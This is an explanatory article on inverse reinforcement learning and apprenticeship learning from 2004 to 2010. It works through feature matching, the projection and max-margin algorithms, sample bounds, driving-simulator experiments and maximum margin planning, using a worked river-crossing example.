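# Apprenticeship learning, Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2004 to 2010

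## What does it mean to learn a goal from watching someone act?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL reverses this by inferring the reward from the behaviour. Apprenticeship learning has the more practical aim of performing a task as well as a person who demonstrates it. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers developed a family of methods that pursue this aim by inferring a reward, and they tried many of them on driving and on mobile robots.

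### Driving as a sequence of choices

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states and a set of actions available in each state. For a car on a highway, a state might record the car's lane and the positions of the cars around it, and an action might be steering into the next lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, when a driver starts to change lanes, the driver behind may make room or speed up. A starting distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so the modeler has to include all of that information in the state.

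Adding a reward function and a discount factor to this description of traffic makes it possible to compare ways of driving. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state, high for cruising safely and very low for a collision (a cost is a negative reward). The discount factor, γ, is a number at least 0 and less than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step of an endless drive adds up to 10. Without discounting, that total would be infinite.

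A policy, π, is a rule that gives the driver's action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total of the rewards along the way:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, and the expectation E averages over the randomness in the traffic and the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Given the whole MDP, including R, standard algorithms can find an optimal or near-optimal policy.

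### Why engineers wanted to learn the reward

The difficulty lies in writing down the reward function R. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and from pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. R needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive competently, but neither believed he could specify those weights with confidence. The goal is easy to state in English, for instance as "personal happiness", but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of lanes and distances. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the robot behaved acceptably. Abbeel and Ng judged from their own work and from conversations in industry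 that the difficulty of specifying rewards was holding reinforcement learning back.

A demonstration is much easier to supply than a reward function. People teach a teenager to drive by showing them how, for example. Most earlier work copied the demonstration, training a program to map each state directly to the action that the demonstrator took there. (The original papers mostly call the demonstrator the expert.) A robot arm could also follow a recorded path, with a penalty for straying from it. But as Abbeel and Ng pointed out, following a recorded path would fail on a highway, because traffic is different each time.

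A program that maps states to actions does better than one that replays a recorded path, because it can react to the cars in front of it. But small errors carry it into states that the demonstrator seldom or never visited, where it has few or no examples to copy and makes larger errors, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They compare two programs that learn to cross a city quickly from example routes. One copies the routes and learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which does not help at an intersection that the demonstrator never reached. The other infers a reward and might learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference it could apply anywhere on the map. The inferred reward can also be used by a robot that moves differently from the demonstrator, even though the best actions for that robot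 may be different.

Copying is still a reasonable method because it is simple and often works, and later versions reduce the drift by asking the expert what to do in the states that the program actually reaches. Learning a reward is more demanding because it requires a model of the environment and a way to compute good policies for each candidate reward. The argument for doing this extra work relies on a premise that Abbeel and Ng attribute to the whole field of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the shortest and most robust description of a task and the one that transfers best to new conditions. The premise is very plausible if the learner recovers the right reward, but whether behaviour can reveal that reward is a separate question.

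### The inverse problem and its missing answer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate his definition. The learner has three things to work from:

1. measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances;
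2. measurements of what the agent's senses took in;
3. a model of the environment.

The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing. According to a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, Russell had scientific as well as engineering motives, since such a method might reverse engineer the reward functions of humans and animals, which are not visible. Ramachandran and Amir likewise distinguish reward learning, where the aim is to learn the reward itself (as when a poker program models its opponent's preferences), from apprenticeship learning, where the reward is a means to a good policy. The distinction matters because a method can find a good policy without finding the right reward.

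Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in terms of MDPs. Their starting point is a test for whether a given reward makes an observed policy optimal. In state s, an optimal driver picks the action a with the largest value of

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, P is the transition probability and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′ with the observed policy. The reward R(s) belongs to the state, so it is the same whichever action the driver takes, and γ multiplies every option alike. Both drop out of the comparison. What remains, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives it, is one inequality for each state and each alternative action: the observed action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those the alternative leads to.

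If the reward is zero everywhere, every V(s′) is zero and every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so every policy passes the test, including the observed one. A driver with this reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so nothing the driver does could contradict an observer who assumed it. A constant reward has the same effect.

Throwing out these trivial answers still leaves many possible rewards. Multiplying a reward that passes by any positive number gives another that passes, and so does adding two that pass, because V is a linear function of R. The remaining rewards can also differ in which states they favour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to state 1, where the preferred action leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator may be seeking a reward in state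 1, but a large reward in state 2 or state 3 could also explain the behaviour, because going to state 1 gives the demonstrator a chance of reaching either one.

Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when the data do not fix a single answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who later proved results about which rewards behaviour can identify, credit Russell with seeing in 1998 that IRL is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. More data of the same kind therefore cannot solve the problem, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes three algorithms. Two are for a learner that knows the entire policy, one with a separate reward for each state and one with a reward built from simpler functions. The third is for a learner that has seen only a finite set of trajectories. In all three, Ng and Russell used the rule of thumb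 of choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. This rule excludes the zero reward and leads to a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But the rule is the algorithm designer's preference, and the demonstrations give no evidence that the driver's real reward separates policies sharply.

### From features to a policy's value

Even a small driving model has far too many states for anyone to learn a separate reward for each from a few demonstrations. The methods that followed mostly describe a state by a short list of measured properties, its features, written φ (phi). One feature might be 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 if it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng assume k such features, each between 0 and 1, and a reward that is a weighted sum of them:

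R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The reward weights w represent the trade-offs that nobody could write down. A collision should have a large negative weight, and the middle lane perhaps a small positive one. To keep rewards between −1 and 1, Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1.

A weighted sum of features can express any reward if every combination of state and action has its own feature, but then the features no longer make the reward shorter to describe. With a short list of features, linearity limits the rewards the sum can express. For example, one weight for speed and another for rain can't express that speed is bad only in the rain, unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

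Putting the weighted sum into the definition of value gives the identity on which much of the later work depends:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

= w · μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is allowed because the weights are the same at every step and on every drive. The quantity left inside, μ(π), is a list of k numbers called the feature expectations of the policy. Each number is the expected discounted total of one feature when someone follows π, and the matching weight in w is how much each unit of that feature is worth. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value under every w, even if they choose different actions in many states.

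A learner can estimate μ without knowing the demonstrator's reward weights w or how the demonstrator reasons. It watches m trips, adds up the discounted features along each one, and averages the totals.

### Four routes across a river

A small example shows both the ambiguity and a second difficulty. A driver on the way to work crosses a river by the bridge or the tunnel, then takes either the back streets or the main street. Feature 1 is 1 for a trip over the bridge, and feature 2 is 1 for a trip through the back streets. Each trip ends after two choices, so discounting is unnecessary and each feature counts once.

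| Route | φ₁ (bridge) | φ₂ (back streets) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, back streets | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ |
| Bridge, main street | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Tunnel, back streets | 0 | 1 | w₂ |
| Tunnel, main street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that a driver always takes the bridge and the main street. This route is optimal whenever w₁ is at least zero and w₂ is at most zero, which covers a quarter of the plane of possible weights. The weights (0.6, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.6) both fit. Now suppose roadworks close the main street to traffic coming off the bridge, so the driver must choose between the bridge with the back streets and the tunnel with the main street. Under the first weights, the bridge route is worth 0.3 and the tunnel route 0, so the driver should stay with the bridge. Under the second, the bridge route is worth −0.3, so the tunnel is better. The two rewards fit everything the observer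 saw equally well but favor opposite choices in the new situation. This weakens the argument that rewards carry over well to new conditions, because a reward that merely fits the demonstrations might not carry over even if the true reward would.

Real drivers are less regular. From here on, our example is a driver who makes ten trips, taking the bridge on three and the back streets on four. The estimated feature expectations are μ = (0.3, 0.4), so the average value of a trip is 0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂. Which weights make this behaviour optimal?

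The two choices contribute separately to the value, so we can check them one at a time. If w₁ is positive, the best policy always takes the bridge, and the driver, who misses it on seven trips in ten, loses an average of 0.7w₁ per trip. If w₁ is negative, the best policy never takes the bridge, and the driver loses 0.3|w₁|. The loss is zero only when w₁ = 0. For the back streets, the loss is 0.6w₂ when w₂ is positive and 0.4|w₂| when it is negative, so w₂ must also be zero. The driver's behavior is therefore optimal only when w = (0, 0).

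The arithmetic can be pictured as a square whose corners are the four routes. Every mixture of routes is a point inside the square or on its edge. Any nonzero weights define a direction, and the farthest point of the square in that direction is always a corner or a whole edge. The driver's point, (0.3, 0.4), lies in the interior, so it is never the farthest. With the regular driver, the observer had too many rewards to choose from. Here only zero weights fit, and they explain nothing because they score every route the same. This problem also arises beyond toy examples. Gammelli and colleagues warn that when the expert is imperfect, the search for weights under which the expert beats every alternative may return only zeros.

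With these features, a learner can get further in two ways. The first is to mix policies instead of looking for one optimal route. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the program picks a policy at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. Suppose it takes the bridge and back streets with probability 0.3, the tunnel and back streets with probability 0.1, and the tunnel and main street with probability 0.6. This mixture gives exactly μ = (0.3, 0.4), so its average value equals the driver's under any weights. Another mixture does the same, with probability 0.3 for the bridge and main street, 0.4 for the tunnel and back streets, and 0.3 for the tunnel and main street. The learner can therefore match the driver's results without determining what the driver wants.

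The other way is to drop the assumption that the driver always chooses the best route. If people take better routes more often than worse ones, but not always, then crossing the bridge on three trips in ten suggests a mild dislike of it, and the weights no longer have to be zero. The inferred weights now depend on what the learner assumes about how people make mistakes.

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng matched the demonstrator's feature expectations. In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published maximum margin planning, which chooses weights that separate the demonstrated behaviour from its alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir computed probabilities over rewards, and Syed and Schapire treated apprenticeship learning as a game against the worst-case reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled noisy choice among whole routes. In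 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended that approach to environments where actions have random outcomes.

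## How can an apprentice do as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward?

An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations does as well as the demonstrator under any reward weights. Abbeel and Ng built a method on this fact in 2004. They showed that an approximate match is good enough, gave two algorithms for finding one, and bounded how long the search takes and how many demonstrations it needs.

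### Why an approximate match is enough

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations. Suppose the apprentice has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the difference in each feature, add the squares and take the square root. Since the value of a policy is w · μ, the difference in value between apprentice and demonstrator is

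|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ 1 × ε

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, meaning its distance from zero. The second line holds because multiplying two lists term by term and adding the results never gives more than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The third line holds because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and a list's length is never greater than the sum of its absolute values.

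The final bound does not contain w, so it holds whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize a reward, but the bound would hold even for someone driving at random. It therefore also holds for the river driver, whose ten trips are optimal only under zero weights. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the argument in 2026 as a way around the ambiguity of rewards.

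The argument applies only to the environment in which the two policies match. If roadworks close the main street, the feature expectations of both drivers change, and the apprentice has no reliable reward for planning a new route.

The apprentice also needs the right features. Suppose the bridge charges a toll at rush hour, and our driver crosses it only on the three trips made at other times. If no feature records the time of day, an apprentice that takes the bridge on a random 30% of trips matches μ_E perfectly and still pays tolls that the driver avoids. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the apprentice's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Gergely Neu and Szepesvári (2012) nevertheless object that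 the method relies on knowing the features precisely, which they consider unrealistic. The toll example suggests they were right to worry, because the matched totals would not reveal the missing feature.

### Two ways to search

There are too many policies for a program to list them all and pick the one closest to μ_E. Two actions in each of 100 states give 2¹⁰⁰ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms instead build a short list, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to add one policy at a time.

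They call the first algorithm the max-margin method. It works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. Call this margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

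Step 2 chooses w to maximize minⱼ w · (μ_E − μ(πⱼ)), where the πⱼ are the policies found so far. If this maximum is at most ε, then under any w, including the true one, at least one of those policies scores no more than ε below the demonstrator.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning part. It resembles Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones. Limiting the length of w makes this step a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. A support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points, which here are μ_E alone and the policies on the list.

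Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes the loop as a contest between two programs. One learns to tell the human from the apprentice, and the other looks for behaviour that the first will classify as human. Christiano prefers to call w a classifier, though he thinks "reward function" is also reasonable. He also explains that step 2 must keep the old policies on the list because a classifier trained only against the latest policy could cycle. In the river driver's case, for example, an apprentice that starts with the bridge and back streets, (1, 1), gets weights of (−0.7, −0.6), which send it to the tunnel and main street, (0, 0). Comparing the driver's point (0.3, 0.4) with that route alone then gives weights of (0.3, 0.4), which send the apprentice back to (1, 1).

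The second algorithm, the projection method, needs no quadratic program. In place of the whole list, it keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are the arrow from that point to the demonstrator:

w = μ_E − μ̄

The program computes the best policy for these weights. If its feature expectations are μ′, the program draws a straight line from μ̄ to μ′ and moves μ̄ to the point on the line nearest to μ_E:

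α = (μ′ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

μ̄ becomes μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄)

The new policy's share of trips in the new mixture is α, and each earlier policy's share is multiplied by 1 − α. The program stops when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection method is a case of a general optimization procedure that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The projection method minimizes half the squared distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and the weights w give the direction in which that quantity falls fastest. At each step they point from the apprentice's latest position to the demonstrator's, so they depend as much on the apprentice as on the demonstrator.

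### The river driver, step by step

For the river driver, μ_E = (0.3, 0.4). Let the apprentice start by always taking the bridge and the back streets, which puts it at (1, 1). The projection method then proceeds like this:

| Step | Apprentice's point μ̄ | Weights w | Best route under w | Distance to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.7, −0.6) | Tunnel, main street | 0.92 |
| 2 | (0.35, 0.35) | (−0.05, 0.05) | Tunnel, back streets | 0.07 |
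| 3 | (0.318, 0.410) | (−0.018, −0.010) | Tunnel, main street | 0.02 |
| 4 | (0.307, 0.395) | (−0.007, 0.005) | Tunnel, back streets | 0.008 |

At step 1 both weights are negative because the apprentice uses the bridge and the back streets more than the driver does, so the best response is to use neither. The point on the line between (1, 1) and (0, 0) nearest to the driver is (0.35, 0.35), so α = 0.65, and the mixture takes the new route on 65% of trips.

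The apprentice now takes the back streets slightly too rarely, so the weight on them turns positive at step 2. The best route is then the tunnel followed by the back streets, at (0, 1). A small step towards it, with α = 0.092, brings the apprentice to (0.318, 0.410). With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the search would stop there. If it continues, the weight on the back streets turns negative again, then positive. The driver's behaviour is the same throughout, so these sign changes can't reflect changes in what the driver wants.

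Treating the last weights, those from step 3, as the driver's reward would be a bad mistake. The best policy under them is to take the tunnel and the main street every time, which puts the apprentice at (0, 0), a distance of 0.5 from the driver. But the mixture at step 3 is within about 0.02 of the driver. If the driver's true weights were (0.6, −0.3), for example, the driver would earn 0.060 on an average trip and the mixture would earn 0.068.

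The mixture at step 3 puts about 32% of trips on the bridge and back streets, 59% on the tunnel and main street, and 9% on the tunnel and back streets. Because the algorithm uses only the totals for each feature, the mixture can include trips on the bridge and back streets even if the driver never combined the two. An apprentice that started from the bridge and main street would have matched the driver's totals about as closely with a mixture that had no such trips. Maximum-entropy IRL later resolved this ambiguity about which mixture to choose.

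The max-margin method finds the same first two routes and the same direction at step 2. It does better at step 3 because it keeps all three routes on its list. The driver's point lies inside the triangle formed by the routes' points, so no weights give the driver a lead over all three routes, and t is zero. Mixing the routes in proportions of 30%, 60% and 10% matches the driver exactly.

### Turning a list of policies into one

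When the search stops, the designer still has to choose the apprentice's policy. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to do this.

The first option is to mix the policies. A quadratic program finds the point nearest to μ_E among all the weighted averages of the policies' feature expectations, and the apprentice uses those weights as the probabilities of picking each policy at the start of a trip. The mixture's feature expectations are the same weighted average, so they match the chosen point exactly. In the projection method, the weights can be updated at each step, as Zahavy and colleagues do in their version, which makes this last quadratic program unnecessary.

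The mixture is an odd result, because the driver picks a policy at random each morning and follows it all day. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that any such mixture has an equivalent single policy, which makes a new random choice in each state. For every state and action, the program computes how often each policy in the mixture takes that action there, with later visits discounted. It averages these frequencies using the mixture's probabilities, then divides by the total for the state to get the new policy's probability of taking that action. For the river mixture at step 3, the new policy takes the bridge with probability 0.32. It always takes the back streets after the bridge, and takes them with probability 0.13 after the tunnel. It has the same value as the mixture under every w.

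The second way is for a person to choose an acceptable policy from the list. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts, so under the true reward at least one part is as good as the mixture. A theorem of Carathéodory's implies that with k features, a person never needs to examine more than k + 1 policies, which is three for the river driver. But the other parts may be much worse. If the driver dislikes the bridge and the back streets with weights of −0.5 each, an average trip is worth −0.35, and the policy of always taking both is worth −1. The person must therefore be able to recognize good driving. This is much easier than writing down a reward function, but it means that the driving results may partly reflect human judgement as well as the algorithm.

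### How long the search takes

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem applies to both algorithms. With k features, the search ends after a number of iterations that is at most of the order of

k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log( k / (ε(1 − γ)) )

The proof shows that each step must bring the apprentice closer to the demonstrator. Let d be the current distance between them and D = √k / (1 − γ) the greatest possible distance between two policies. One step multiplies d by at most D / √(D² + d²). This guarantees good progress when d is large, but the guarantee weakens as d shrinks because the factor approaches 1. For the river driver, where each feature counts once per trip and D is √2, the first step was guaranteed to reduce the distance to at most 84% of its initial value, and actually reduced it to 8%.

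The bound is usually this pessimistic. For 15 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the inequality in the proof allows about 11,000 iterations, but Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the bound using known results about the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. They also proposed a faster variant that can reduce the probability of one policy in the mixture without shrinking all of them together. Its iteration count grows only with log(1/ε), and it came closer to the demonstrator than the original did in both of their tests, a 5 by 5 grid and a three-lane driving simulator.

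Each iteration also involves solving a reinforcement learning problem, which takes the most computation. Abbeel and Ng's proofs assume exact solutions, but they report that approximate ones present no special difficulty. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) builds on the same loop and explicitly allows each new policy to be only near-optimal.

### How many demonstrations it takes

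So far μ_E has been known exactly, but a learner has to estimate it from trips. The second theorem gives a number of independent trips m that is large enough for the apprentice to come within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

The proof allows half of ε for error in the estimate and half for the search. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature. This inequality limits how often an average of independent measurements is far from its true mean.

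Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator has 15 features, so k = 15. If ε(1 − γ) is 0.1, the apprentice may fall short by a tenth of the highest value that any policy could have. With δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 and the natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so m is about 19,000. If each trip lasted two minutes, this would be more than 600 hours of driving, whereas the demonstrator in the experiments drove once for two minutes.

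The theorem gives a sufficient number of trips, but far fewer may be enough. Part of the excess comes from how the proof measures distance. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the greatest possible loss is the largest gap in any single feature, which is never more than the straight-line distance. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for their own algorithm without the factor k outside the logarithm, and they believed the improvement applied to the projection method too.

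Even the improved bound is very loose. Brown and Niekum ran the projection method on 200 random 9 by 9 grids and computed what Syed and Schapire's bound guaranteed. After one demonstration, it limited the apprentice's loss to 142.59. With their discount factor of 0.9 and one active feature per cell, no policy could have lost more than 10, so the guarantee was uninformative. Brown and Niekum's own estimate, which uses probabilities over rewards, gave a limit of 0.94 from one demonstration. Syed and Schapire's bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach that figure. The two limits differ in kind, however, because Brown and Niekum's depends on a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) also judged the earlier bounds too loose and built on Brown and Niekum's approach in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement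 Learning*, which aimed to let robots determine when they had seen enough demonstrations.

The theorem is more useful for showing what the number of required demonstrations depends on than for the exact numbers it gives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this number depends on the number of features, not on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. A designer who adds features to avoid missing something important, like the toll on the bridge, therefore needs more demonstrations.

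### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments tested how well a program could learn from a few demonstrations when the state space was large. They used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. The program could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had its own feature, with a 10% chance of a randomly drawn positive weight and a weight of zero otherwise. Abbeel and Ng discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions. The discount factor was 0.99, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy for the hidden reward.

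With μ_E known exactly, the two algorithms approached it at similar speeds over 30 iterations, averaged over 40 runs, and the projection method was slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then estimated μ_E from varying numbers of trajectories and compared their method with three ways of copying the demonstrator:

- The first repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere.
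- The second chose actions in each region with the same frequencies as the demonstrator had in that region.
- The third always took the demonstrator's most common action in the region.

The inverse method came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than any of the others needed. It needed even fewer when it was told in advance which regions carried rewards. The two region-by-region copiers did better than the cell-by-cell copier at first because they could generalize, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because their rules could not vary the action within a region, as the best policy does. For comparison, the theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features and the same tolerances as before.

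The test favoured the inverse method because the reward really was a weighted sum of the features, the demonstrator was perfect, and the program had an exact model of the grid, which none of the copiers used. The score was also that of the best policy on the program's list, judged by the true reward, and a real designer might choose a worse one. The large advantage over cell-by-cell copying is still convincing, because a copier has to see most of the 16,384 cells to learn what to do in them, while the inverse method only has to estimate 64 totals.

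### Five styles of driving

The second experiment used a highway simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and because it could not brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five recorded the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips as lanes, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision.

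One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, giving 1,200 measurements per style. The "nice" style was to avoid collisions above all and otherwise prefer lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. The third was to keep to the right lane and leave the road to avoid cars, and the fourth was to drive off-road on the right and come back to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and picked a policy by inspection.

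They judged that the apprentice reproduced the style in every case. Nobody had written down a reward for any of the styles, so they could not measure the apprentice's value. Instead, they published videos and a comparison of feature expectations. These are their figures for three of the styles. The lane figures can be read as shares of driving time, and the weights are the ones that produced the chosen policy.

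| Style | | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Apprentice | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Apprentice | 0.1332 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
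| | Weight | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Middle lane | Demonstrator | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Apprentice | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them. The signs of the weights for the nice and nasty drivers are what one would expect, but the middle-lane driver's weights show why it is risky to read more into them. That driver never used the left or right lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence about which was worse, yet the weight on the right lane is nearly twice as negative as the weight on the left. The driver was also supposed to be indifferent to collisions, but the weight on collisions is slightly positive.

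The apprentice also matches some styles less closely than others. The nasty apprentice spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the demonstrator. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a close match for the mixture but not for a single policy chosen from the list.

Distance in feature expectations also weights every feature equally, whatever its importance. Across the six features that Abbeel and Ng report, the nice apprentice is about 0.05 away from its demonstrator, nearly all of it due to lane choice. An apprentice that matched the lanes perfectly but spent 5% of its time in collisions would have been just as close. Brown and Niekum measured how far three policies were from a single demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes, using the largest gap in any one feature. The gap was 5.51 for a safe policy that preferred the right lane, 4.11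 for one that deliberately hit cars, and 1.93 for one that ignored other cars. The safe policy had the largest gap because collisions are rarer than time spent in a lane. A very small distance would still have guaranteed good driving, but a larger one was a poor guide to which policy was safest.

The apprentice may also be unable to match the expert closely. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the apprentice cannot learn how to. Collecting stars then best distinguishes the two players, so the weights reward it. The apprentice may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by assuming that the reinforcement learning step finds the best policy for any weights, in the same MDP that the demonstrator faces. A robot whose body differs from its teacher's would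 not satisfy that assumption.

The method matches the demonstrator's totals whenever it can, whatever the demonstrator is doing. The nasty apprentice was in collision 13% of the time, slightly more than its teacher. The algorithm reproduces a high collision total like any other, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who wants to crash from one who is bad at avoiding it. A clumsy demonstrator would therefore produce a clumsy apprentice, which is why Syed and Schapire complained that the guarantee keeps the apprentice from doing better than the expert as well as from doing worse.

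## How did margin and game-theoretic methods choose among the many rewards that fit?

Abbeel and Ng's apprentice can match the demonstrator without determining which reward is right. That is little help to an engineer who needs the reward itself, for instance to plan routes over ground the demonstrator never crossed. In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich set out to learn such rewards for outdoor robots, whose planning software needs a cost for every patch of terrain. A year later, Syed and Schapire instead looked for a policy that would do well even if the true reward were the least favourable one.

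### A margin that grows with the mistake

Maximum margin planning starts from n examples. Each is a map with features, a start and a goal, and the route that a teacher chose. One list of weights w has to serve for all the maps. Write μᵢ for the feature totals of the teacher's route on map i, and μ(y) for those of any other route y on the same map. Requiring only that the teacher's route score at least as well as the others would let in the zero reward again, so Ratliff and colleagues require a lead:

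w · μᵢ ≥ w · μ(y) + Lᵢ(y), for every route y on map i

The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how different y is from the teacher's route. A natural choice is the number of places y visits that the teacher did not. A route that strays in one place must then score at least 1 less than the teacher's, and a route that strays in fifty places at least 50 less. Setting all the weights to zero no longer works, because every route would score the same. Very large weights would meet the requirement too easily, so the method picks the shortest weight vector that meets it. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss so that places close to the teacher's route added little to it.

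The regular driver always crosses by the bridge and then uses the main street. A quarter of all possible weights made this driver optimal. If the loss is the number of choices on which a route differs from the driver's, the margin requires the bridge to be worth at least 1 and the back streets at most −1. The shortest weight vector that meets both requirements is (1, −1).

The method's single answer depends on the designer's loss function as well as the driver's behavior. When roadworks force a choice between the bridge with the back streets and the tunnel with the main street, both options are worth 0 under these weights. If the designer counts a wrong river crossing as two mistakes, the weights become (2, −1) and the bridge route scores higher, even though the driver did the same thing in both cases.

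### Planning with a bonus for mistakes

A real map has too many routes to check one by one, but the teacher's route beats them all if it beats the one with the largest value of w · μ(y) + Lᵢ(y). To find that route, the program adds a bonus to the reward of every place off the teacher's route and then plans on the altered map, a step called loss-augmented planning. This is still an ordinary planning problem, because the loss is a sum over places and so the bonus only changes the rewards on the map.

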